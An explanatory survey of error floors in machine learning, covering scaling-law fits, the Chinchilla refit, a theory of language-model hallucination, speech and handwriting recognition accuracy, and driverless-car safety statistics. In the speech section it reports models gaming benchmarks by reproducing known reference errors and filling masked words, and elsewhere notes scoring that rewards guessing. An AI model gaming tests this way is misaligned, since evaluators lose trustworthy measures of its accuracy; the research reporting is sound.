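Besides testing people, researchers can estimate what accuracy is possible by measuring how a machine's error rate changes as its training data increases, then extrapolating the curve. Since 2017 they have found that such curves follow a simple formula over a wide range. The formula often includes a constant that looks like an error floor, but this constant is much harder to measure than the rest of the curve.

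### Error as a power of the training data

At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained neural networks on small parts of large datasets, then roughly doubled the amount of data again and again, looking for the best network size each time. Over most of the range, the error followed a power law:

e(m) = a × m^(−b)

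Here m is the number of training examples, and the exponent b sets how steeply the error falls. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−b), so halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. Language models were measured by their loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next.

| Task | Measure | Exponent b | Data needed to halve it |
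|---|---|---:|---:|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Top-1 error rate | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Transcribing speech | Character error rate | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German into English | Share of words or word pieces wrong | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Theory had predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, meaning that halving the error would take four times or twice as much data, respectively. Better network designs lowered the error for a given amount of data but hardly changed the exponent.

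One speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) stopped improving at about 170 hours of training recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. Larger networks trained on the same recordings kept improving, so these plateaus came from the size of the network.

Hestness and colleagues divided the curve into three regions. With very little data, a network can only guess, as theirs did on ImageNet with fewer than about 25 pictures per class. The power-law region comes next, followed by an "irreducible error region", where more data no longer helps. They reached this last region only on toy problems. They counted wrong labels among the causes of irreducible error, so their irreducible error can be higher than the true error floor.

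*Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) analyzes a simplified problem in which the amount of noise in the input is known, so the floor can be calculated. Once the error due to limited training data is small compared with the floor, more examples barely reduce the total error. In most real tasks, researchers don't know the floor and have to infer it from the curve. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) requires its formula to include an irreducible error, so it assumes the constant from the start.

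### The same early results with and without a floor

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of cases wrong after training on a first batch of data. One possible curve has a constant of 1%, and another has none:

with a constant: e = 1% + 9% × n^(−0.3)

without: e = 10% × n^(−0.256)

Here n is the amount of data as a multiple of the first batch.

| Data (n) | Error with a 1% constant | Error with no constant |
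|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 8.31% | 8.37% |
| 4 | 6.94% | 7.01% |
| 8 | 5.82% | 5.87% |
| 16 | 4.92% | 4.92% |
| 1,000 | 2.13% | 1.71% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.14% | 0.29% |

Up to 16 batches, the curves stay within 0.08 percentage points of each other. A test of 10,000 items has a standard error of about 0.25 points at these error rates, so it is too small to distinguish them. Hundreds of thousands of items might be enough, but only if the true curve had exactly one of these two shapes. But at a million batches, one error rate is four times the other. The speech results available in 2010 had the same weakness, and the floor fitted to them turned out to be far too high.

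Without a constant term, each halving of the error takes 15 times as much data as the last. With the 1% constant, going from 10% to 5% also takes 15 times the data, but going from 5% to 2.5% takes another 26 times, and from 2.5% to 1.25% another 390 times. No amount of data would halve the error again, because it can't fall below 1%. In a task with many steps, the 1% could apply at every step.

The computer scientist Ed Felten's model for Princeton CITP, in which machine error falls exponentially past a fixed human rate, has no constant term either. It describes error over time rather than against resources, but it is compatible with a power law in resources if resources grow exponentially. With an exponent of 0.3, a developer who increases its data tenfold each year halves the error each year. If the data only doubles each year, halving the error takes over three years. Felten's curve therefore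 depends both on investment continuing to grow and on error having no floor above zero.

Felten also worked out what falling error would be worth. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, the average value of an answer is

R − e × (R − W)

The machine adds nothing until its error rate falls below people's, and by the time its rate is half of theirs, it has delivered half the gain it can ever deliver. Felten concluded that most of the benefit arrives in a fairly short period after the machine passes people, and he used this to argue against an explosion of machine intelligence. A constant would reduce the total gain, or eliminate it if the constant were above the human error rate. When mistakes are very costly, the error rate at which the machine becomes worth using matters more than the point at which it passes people. If a mistake costs 10,000 times what a right answer earns, the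 machine isn't worth using until its error rate is below about 0.01%, and with a constant of 0.02% it never would be.

### The constant in language models

A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Even a perfect model cannot predict every token, because a writer can continue most sentences in several ways. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, which measures this unpredictability.

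Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss of models trained on images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the rest as loss that a better model could remove. They could not meaningfully estimate the constant for language, even with the largest models of the time.

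Two years later, Google DeepMind's researchers did estimate one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. They fitted this formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

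The second term is the added loss from limited model size, and the third is the added loss from limited training. The constant E is the estimated entropy of the text. A value of 1.69 means that a perfect model's uncertainty would, on average, equal that of a choice among 5.4 equally likely tokens.

The formula became known by the name of a model they trained, Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce it. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. Their best fit was:

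L = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

The new constant had a standard error of 0.03, so it differed from the original by about four standard errors. The original team confirmed that their fitting software had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the software stopped too early. This also produced very narrow margins of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would have required about 600,000 training runs.

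The change affects the remaining room for improvement more than the predicted loss. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With unrounded values, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.921, which is 0.228 above the constant, and the new formula predicts 1.974, which is 0.157 above the constant. The predictions differ by less than 3%, but the gap that a bigger model or more text could close is almost a third smaller under the new formula.

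The refit supports the main practical advice from Hoffmann and colleagues, which was to increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the constant drops out of the calculation of the best balance between the two, so it has no effect on such advice. A formula can therefore be very useful for planning even if it gives a poor estimate of the floor.

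The constant also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same kind of formula to C4, a collection of web pages, and its result corresponds to a constant of about 1.87. Another collection, or another way of dividing words into tokens, would give a different constant, so neither value is the entropy of English in general.

Leaving out the constant causes problems too. For six models in the Pythia series, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that omitting it changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the fit much worse. A change in the exponent can partly offset a change in the constant, as in the classifier example. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that researchers typically use too few model sizes to separate the two at all, and that a fitted constant is "not a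 measurement of the irreducible error".

Small experiments add further uncertainty. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with many different settings, such as how fast the model learns. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, no scaling law was visible. They needed 256 for an accurate one, and still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the computing power of a training run rose further above that of the runs used to fit the formula.

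The lowest loss any model has reached gives a firmer limit. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from published models to a constant of 0.593 bits per byte on its test text. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, so the floor for that text can hardly be higher than that. The floor could be well below 0.593, since that estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

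### Prediction loss and mistakes on a task

Knowing the exact entropy of text would not tell us the lowest possible error rate on a task. Suppose people answer a sum with "4" half the time and "four" the other half. Nobody can predict which they will write, so a model's average loss on that word cannot go below 0.69 nats. But both answers are right, so the model can still answer every such question correctly.

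A model's average loss can also be close to its floor while the model fails at something important. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a medical question, and the model's loss on those tokens is 3 above its floor, the average loss is only 0.0003 higher as a result.

A small difference in loss can matter a lot. Chinchilla used about as much computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but much less training text. The two fitted formulas give Chinchilla an estimated loss only 0.03 to 0.05 lower than Gopher's, but it did much better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. It answered 67.5% of the questions correctly, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

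Henighan and colleagues found a similar effect in models trained to generate small pictures and then adapted to classify ImageNet photographs. As the models grew, the loss on generating pictures levelled off near its constant term, but the classification error rate kept falling. Most of what the models have left to learn about a picture's pixels may be useless detail, but a little of it may help them tell two animals apart.

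Lower loss does not guarantee steady progress on every task. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier result that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. They also assume, following other work, that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss. Loss may therefore be a good guide to a model's relative ability, but the constant in the curve is still little evidence of the model's lowest possible error rate.

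When a task has no settled answer, the unpredictability limits what a machine can do. Majumdar notes that a larger model or more training data does not change the part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability. If the output is too unreliable for a business as a result, the remedy is to redefine the task so that the machine handles only the part that has a settled answer.

### Error floors estimated from disagreement

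Ishida and colleagues estimate a floor without a scaling curve, by averaging the share of labellers in the minority on each item. With few labellers, the estimate tends to be too low. If an image is equally likely to belong to either class, the minority share should be 50%. But three labellers will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average minority share is only 25%.

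Ushio and colleagues prove that this bias can only lower the estimate and that, if most items are clear, it shrinks quickly as labellers are added. The bias therefore cannot explain why the CIFAR-10 estimate is too high, which they attribute to the labels people gave to shrunken photographs.

They propose a correction for such distorted labels, which needs one ordinary label for each item as well as the labellers' votes. A program sorts the items by the share of people who chose a label such as "animal", then adjusts these shares to fit the ordinary labels without changing the order of the items. If 10% of people called certain blurred photographs animals, but none of those photographs has the ordinary label "animal", the program lowers the 10% to zero. This correction gave much more plausible floors for CIFAR-10.

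The correction assumes that the more doubtful labellers are about an image, the more ambiguous it really is. It is not enough for the probabilities to be correct on average. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two classes that never overlap, so the true error floor is zero. If half the items belong to each class, a method that gives every item a 50% chance of belonging to each is correct on average, but it puts the floor at 50%.

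Ishida and colleagues also estimated an error floor of 3.5% for separating certain kinds of clothing from other items in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images. A standard network came close, with an error rate of 3.9% when they scored it against a randomly chosen labeller's answer. But the floor is for predicting what a labeller will say, including any mistakes.

The same problem is clearer in their estimates for ICLR, a machine learning conference. They put the error floor for predicting which papers ICLR accepts at 6.8% to 9.6%, depending on the year. The calculation treats each decision as a random draw, with odds that depend on the reviewers' average score. But the people who make the decisions also have the reviews and the paper, so the estimate measures how uncertain the decision is to somebody who knows only the score. A better-informed reader might predict it more accurately.

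### False statements and facts seen once

Researchers have also derived lower limits on language models' errors mathematically. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training makes some false statements likely even if everything in the training text is true. Their argument concerns base models, which have learned to imitate text but have not yet been trained as assistants.

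They first turn the model into a judge of true and false statements. Half the statements in the judge's test are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible false ones chosen at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of plausible false statements. If T is the number of valid statements, then:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − T/F − δ

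If the judge gets 10% of its test wrong, the model must produce errors at least 20% of the time, minus the two corrections. The first correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than valid ones. For a birthday, 364 dates are wrong, and the only valid answers are the correct date and "I don't know".

The second correction, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements occur in the training text. Training usually makes δ small, because if the two differed, raising or lowering all those probabilities together would reduce the loss.

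A model can't work out a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. Suppose 20% of the birthdays mentioned in the training text occur only once. About 20% of the next mentions would then concern people who have not appeared before, according to an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess these people's birthdays, so it should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include questions or "I don't know" answers.

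The exact theorem is weaker with less training data because it subtracts a term for chance, (35 + 6 ln n)/√n, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls from 20% to under 8%, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. With a billion, it is about 19%.

Anyone who looks up the birthday can answer correctly, so this limit is not an error floor for the task. Other errors that Kalai and colleagues discuss come from the model's design. An old-fashioned language model that predicts each word from only the previous two has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" to end "She lost it and was completely out of". It must be wrong at least half the time across that sentence and the same sentence starting with "He". Similarly, one 2025 model repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spelled the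 word out first counted them correctly.

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that false statements are inevitable. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never be wrong, and the theorem would not apply to it because it would be a badly calibrated imitation of ordinary text. Rejection in character recognition avoids errors in the same way, and it also leaves some cases unanswered.

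They blame test scoring for the fact that models seldom take this escape. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer therefore expects 0.3 points for guessing and none for declining. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a stated share t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect to score

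0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

and should decline. Search engines do not remove the problem, because a search can fail and the usual scoring still rewards a guess when it does.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics treats trivial and serious mistakes alike, and that it cannot handle a question whose meaning depends on something the user has not said. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 version counts a statement as true only if it can appear in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a true fact that was absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the analyst decide which statements are errors, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors.

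New scoring rules also have not been proven to make models much more truthful. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) shows in a small experiment that instructions alone can have a large effect. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were tested on 50 questions and told to decline if the evidence was lacking. They never answered when they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. By the rule of three, zero failures on 50 questions is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

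## Speech and handwriting recognition since 2022

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, works much like the language models that make false statements. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of speech, over 300 times as much as Microsoft had used for Switchboard. One part of the network encodes the sound, and another writes the transcript one token at a time, based on the sound and the words already written. Many later recognisers use a similar design. It makes recognisers good at inferring barely audible words, but they can also produce fluent sentences when nobody has spoken.

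### The latest word error rates

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of speech recognisers by average word error rate (WER) over eight English test sets. In March 2026 the lowest average was 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper Large v3, from 2023. By November the best systems were at about 4.4%, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026). The lowest average therefore fell by about a fifth in eight months, which does not look like a plateau.

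Error rates differ greatly between kinds of speech. The audiobook results below come from the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, and the next three results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026). The radio result comes from *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), by Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues. The meeting result comes from *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (2026).

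| Speech | WER | System |
|---|---:|---|
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 1.2% | Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 2.2% | Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR |
| Scripted requests to voice assistants | 1.6% | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 |
| European Parliament speeches | 1.7% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Company earnings calls | 4.1% | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 |
| Callers to religious radio programmes | 7.6% | Whisper Large v3 Turbo |
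| Meetings | 10.6% | Qwen3-ASR |

Faria and colleagues measured a 2.3% error rate on Switchboard telephone calls. This is lower than the last three results, but IBM had tuned that system on the same calls.

On clear audiobooks, progress has nearly stopped. Alibaba's previous version had a word error rate of 1.19% and the new one has 1.23%, a difference of about 20 words in five hours of speech. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to mistakes in the reference transcripts. The Alibaba report also lists a rate of 0.67% for a rival system, FireRedAudio, but FireRedAudio did worse than Alibaba's system on the harder audiobooks, and its developers may have scored it differently.

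The two Alibaba versions differ much more on harder material. On seven Asian languages in GigaSpeechBench, the average error rate fell from 22.5% with the old version to 15.1% with the new one. The new version gets 0.36% of characters wrong in Japanese sentences from one easy test, but 18.5% in the Japanese part of GigaSpeechBench. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 has an average error rate of 2.7% on German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. *Sada-ASR* (2026) quotes a word error rate of 24.5% for the same system on six Arabic test sets, but this figure is approximate because scorers treated punctuation differently.

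### Errors in the references

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, found so many mistakes in the reference transcripts for two of the leaderboard's test sets that it corrected them by hand. One transcript of a European Parliament speech, for example, left out the speaker's opening "Thank you". After the corrections, recognisers' WERs fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points on the parliamentary speeches and 5.6 points on the earnings calls. The company dropped a set of meetings recorded with a distant microphone, because correcting its transcripts would have required too many judgement calls. Some of the errors recognisers appear to make in meetings may therefore be mistakes in the reference transcripts.

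If the leaderboard's references contain the same mistakes, these two test sets alone add about 1.1 points to its eight-set average. Without those points, the average would have fallen from 4.3% to 3.3% between March and November 2026, a drop of nearly a quarter.

Systems can also score well by fitting the tests. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports that several models reproduced known mistakes in reference transcripts and filled in words that the researchers had masked in the recording. In May 2026, the organisers of the Open ASR Leaderboard added private test sets to make this harder (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). The default average excludes these sets, so some of the fall to 4.4% may still come from fitting the public tests. Such fitting is unlikely to explain all of the recent progress, since Scribe v2 had a WER of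 1.6% on Artificial Analysis's private recordings.

### People and machines on the same recordings

Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center had people transcribe about nine hours of American religious radio and compared Whisper's transcripts with theirs. Whisper's WER was 5.1%. When a second person transcribed 100 of the 599 clips, the two human transcripts differed on 2.6% of the words.

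Whisper's disadvantage is larger than these figures suggest, because both include the mistakes in the reference transcript. If the two people were equally accurate and seldom made the same mistake, each got about 1.3% of the words wrong and Whisper about 3.9%, or three times as many. Pew used a fast version of Whisper that is well behind the best systems on the leaderboard, and a better system would narrow the gap.

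In loud noise, machines can now do better than ordinary listeners. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 people transcribed short recordings of sentences, which they could replay. They got 4.9% of the words wrong in clean recordings and 14.4% in noisy ones. Parakeet, Nvidia's speech recogniser, got 3.0% and 5.0% wrong. In the 1990s, car noise had raised a machine's word error rate to 12.8%, while people's stayed at about 1%.

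The listeners in that older study were much more accurate on clean speech than the 20 in the new one, so careful transcribers might still match Parakeet. The two studies also used different noise and sentences. Still, noise clearly reduces the best machines' accuracy far less than it used to.

Speech recognisers get part of their advantage from guessing words from context, which helps little with a number plate. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested Whisper and a Google recogniser on New Jersey number plates read over impaired audio, like that of emergency radio. Human listeners generally did better than every machine. Newer recognisers might do better, but a low WER on sentences is not enough reason for a police dispatcher to trust one with plates.

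### Accents and whispered speech

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), is the best-known evidence of unequal error rates. It tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on about 20 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the recognisers got 35% of the Black speakers' words wrong and 19% of the white speakers'. The gap was just as large when both groups said the same phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it.

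Error rates have fallen a lot since then, but it is less clear what has happened to the gap. The leaderboard's test of long recordings includes CORAAL, the collection of African American speech that Koenecke's team used. Srivastav and colleagues report a best average error rate of 7.3% across CORAAL and three collections of talks and business calls, but the rates for the individual collections could differ greatly.

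Other accents still cause trouble. Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, a modified Whisper, on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional accents, some of them from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. Although each man spoke into his own microphone in a quiet room, about 10% of the transcript was wrong, and most of the errors changed the meaning. The usual scoring would have given a higher error rate, because they counted "some of us" for "summer's" as one error rather than three. They may also have missed some errors, because they made the reference transcript by correcting the machine's, and people who have read a transcript tend to hear the words in it.

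*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that two recognisers had word error rates of 2% to 3% on clear audiobooks but about 38% on Nepali-accented English. The recordings also differed in other ways, so accent may not account for the whole increase.

The way people speak can matter as much as their accent. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recognisers on one person's dictation. On normal speech in a quiet room, Zoom's recogniser had a WER of 7.4% and one from OpenAI had 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's WER rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's to 8.8%.

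Zoom's system and Qwen3-ASR both failed mostly by leaving words out. Qwen3-ASR did so because Mansoor and colleagues had used a separate program to detect speech, which discarded whispers before they reached the recogniser. With a less strict setting on that program, the share of whispered words left out fell from 32% to 6%. The problem extended beyond one speaker's voice. In whispered recordings of 107 other people, four systems left out between 7% and 31% of the words, and six left out under 2%.

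### Text that nobody spoke

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran Whisper on 13,140 short clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by brain damage. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged the invented text harmful in 38% of those cases, for example because it described violence. Invented text was more common for people who paused for longer.

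Such errors have little effect on the average WER. If one clip in 100 contains an invented sentence as long as the clip's real speech, the average rises by about one percentage point.

Newer versions of Whisper still have the problem. De Oliveira and colleagues found that Whisper models sometimes repeated phrases over and over when transcribing noisy recordings. In the worst case, the word error rate was over 2,000%, or more than 20 errors for every word spoken. Whisper left out fewer words than the other recognisers but added the most in heavy noise.

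CrisperWhisper's developers claimed that it invented much less text than the original Whisper. In the British recordings, Harrington and colleagues found 69 stretches of speech that they could not understand even after repeated listening. CrisperWhisper wrote something for 57 of them. Some of that text may have been right, but nobody could check. It skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps. A human transcriber can write "[unintelligible]", which is a form of rejection.

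Developers have started to train speech recognisers not to invent text. In the last stages of training, Alibaba penalises its recogniser for invented text in proportion to the text's length. It also includes recordings with real repetitions so that the recogniser does not learn to delete them. Alibaba's technical report does not give a separate rate of invented text, so the effect is hard to judge.

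Britain's Ministry of Justice uses a speech recogniser to transcribe and summarise probation meetings. Harrington and colleagues note that the ministry publishes the number of meetings and an estimate of the time saved, but nothing on accuracy. Staff in such jobs are supposed to check AI transcripts, but checking is harder when the wrong words make sense, and sometimes staff see only the summary.

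### Reading old handwriting

Machines could read single handwritten digits almost perfectly by the early 2010s, and handwriting recognition has since moved to whole pages. The historian Mark Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy test language models on 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, about 10,000 words in all. *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?*, Humphries's October 2025 post, describes the documents as written in dozens of hands, from near-illiterate scrawl to formal script. Humphries and Leddy chose documents unlikely to be in the models' training data, though they could not be certain.

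Their strict score counts every difference from the reference, including capitalization and punctuation. The relaxed score ignores both, because writers of the period used them inconsistently and it is often unclear whether a letter is a capital. Most of the results below come from *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, which Humphries published in November 2025.

| Model | Strict CER | Strict WER | Relaxed CER | Relaxed WER |
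|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10.45% | 15.65% | 7.47% | 9.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |

Transkribus, the best-known specialised program, has a character error rate (CER) of about 8% on such documents, which falls to about 3% after training on dozens of pages of the user's own material.

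Humphries ran every document through Gemini ten times, but the output hardly changed from run to run, so this did not make the sample much larger. With only 50 documents (letters, legal papers, minutes and journals), a few with difficult handwriting could noticeably change the result.

### The missing human test

Humphries concluded that Gemini 3 was as accurate as the best human transcribers. He mainly compares it with professional transcription services, which he says guarantee a CER of 1% on legible text. Gemini meets that standard on its relaxed score but not on its strict one. His October post, however, gives the guarantee as 1% of words. That standard is much harder to meet because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error, and Gemini misses it even on the relaxed score.

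A company's accuracy guarantee also doesn't measure how well its transcribers do, since it covers only legible text and they may do better than promised. The other human figures Humphries cites come from people copying typed text. Experienced typists in a 1980s study averaged a CER of 0.95%, and one of the best ever recorded had a rate of 0.23%. He argues that people must do worse on handwriting, but most of the typists' mistakes were typing slips, which a careful transcriber would correct on rereading. A fair test would have experts transcribe the same 50 documents with time to check their work, and score the results against a reference made by other people.

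### Errors that look right

A human typist who hits the wrong key usually produces an obvious non-word, but Gemini almost never does. Humphries found that 61% of Gemini's errors replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as standard spelling, punctuation or capitals. Gemini preserved old spellings about 99% of the time, but where it "corrected" one, a reader of the transcript would have no reason to check the original. Such changes matter little to someone looking for a letter by its subject, but they remove evidence needed to study how people spelled or whether a clerk was literate.

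In an early trial, Gemini corrected a number instead of copying it. A merchant's book from Albany in 1758 records a loaf of sugar with the figure "145", at 1 shilling and 4 pence, for a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. Gemini wrote "14 lb 5 oz" instead of "145". This fits the total, since 229 pence at 16 pence a pound buys 14 pounds 5 ounces. Humphries was understandably impressed, but he had asked for an exact transcription. If the clerk had made an arithmetic mistake, the same kind of correction could have hidden it.

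Humphries found no invented passages in his 50 documents. One reader commented that Gemini had skipped whole lines and substituted words in theirs.

### Comparing several transcriptions

Errors that look right are hard to find by proofreading, but another model may not make the same ones. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a 2026 post, Humphries compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcription with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. He marked every word where either of the other two differed from Gemini 3 Pro's and checked those words against the original page.

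Gemini 3 Pro made 139 errors, not counting capitalization and punctuation. The comparison flagged 374 places, about 4% of the text, which included 106 of these errors. Correcting those 106 errors cut the relaxed word error rate from 1.33% to 0.33% and the relaxed character error rate from 0.69% to 0.23%. Checking a random 4% of the text would have found only five or six errors.

The other 33 errors remained because all three models had made the same mistake. About a third were modernised spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss", and another third were page numbers or words on damaged paper. Like Knight and Leveson's separately written programs, the models did not fail independently, so a word can be wrong even when all three agree on it. The result also depends on a person catching every flagged error, and a tired reader might miss some. Humphries found that letting another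 model make the corrections no longer helps, because recent models introduce about as many errors as they remove.

In speech recognition, an automatic vote among several recognisers can be enough to reduce errors. *Sommelier* (2026) combined Whisper with two other recognisers and cut the word error rate on audiobooks and talks from 6.26% to 3.92%. Some of that gain may come from the quality of the added recognisers rather than the vote, since versions of both score better than Whisper on the leaderboard.

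### Other languages, and whether handwriting has levelled off

Humphries tested only English. Readers of his posts report that Gemini does very well on clear handwriting in French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and one thinks the difficulty of the handwriting matters more than the language. Another, who works with Polish documents, found that no other model came close to Gemini, which makes it harder to catch errors by comparing models from different companies. These are individual impressions without error rates, and none concerns a non-Latin script.

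The relaxed score on English documents shows no sign of a plateau. Gemini's relaxed CER fell by about two thirds between versions 2.5 and 3, after a similar improvement in the generation before. The strict score has less room to improve. Even after Humphries had corrected most of the misread words, the strict CER was 1.25%, and about one percentage point of that came from capitals and punctuation, many of them ambiguous on the page. A better model may therefore seem to improve little on the strict score. A sample of 10,000 words will soon be too small to measure further gains on the relaxed score.

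## Automated driving against the human crash rate, 2016–2026

Police have recorded people's driving accidents for decades, whereas nobody has fairly tested how accurately experts read old handwriting. Driving is also dangerous, and machines now do it unsupervised on a large scale. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

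Human drivers are hard to beat on deaths per mile. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. The chance of driving a mile without a death was therefore 99.9999989%, or almost eight nines.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were no more deadly than that. For 95% confidence, the number of miles n must be large enough that a fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death:

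(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the rule of three from safety engineering, with miles as the exposure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died during that driving, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for two harder tasks, and for less severe outcomes:

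| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

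Google's 55 cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles by themselves by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show such cars were safe before the public used them.

Fleets have since grown substantially. The Verge Today (2026) reports that about 3,000 Waymo vehicles drive over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

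A much safer system would need far fewer miles than that, though more than the RAND formula implies. For a fleet whose true death rate is 80% below average, the formula gives 177 million miles, but it relies on the bell curve, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Average drivers would cause only about two deaths in that distance, so even zero deaths would not be statistically significant. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. Average drivers would cause 6.3 deaths over that distance, so two or fewer would be significant, and the safer fleet would have an 87% chance of achieving that result.

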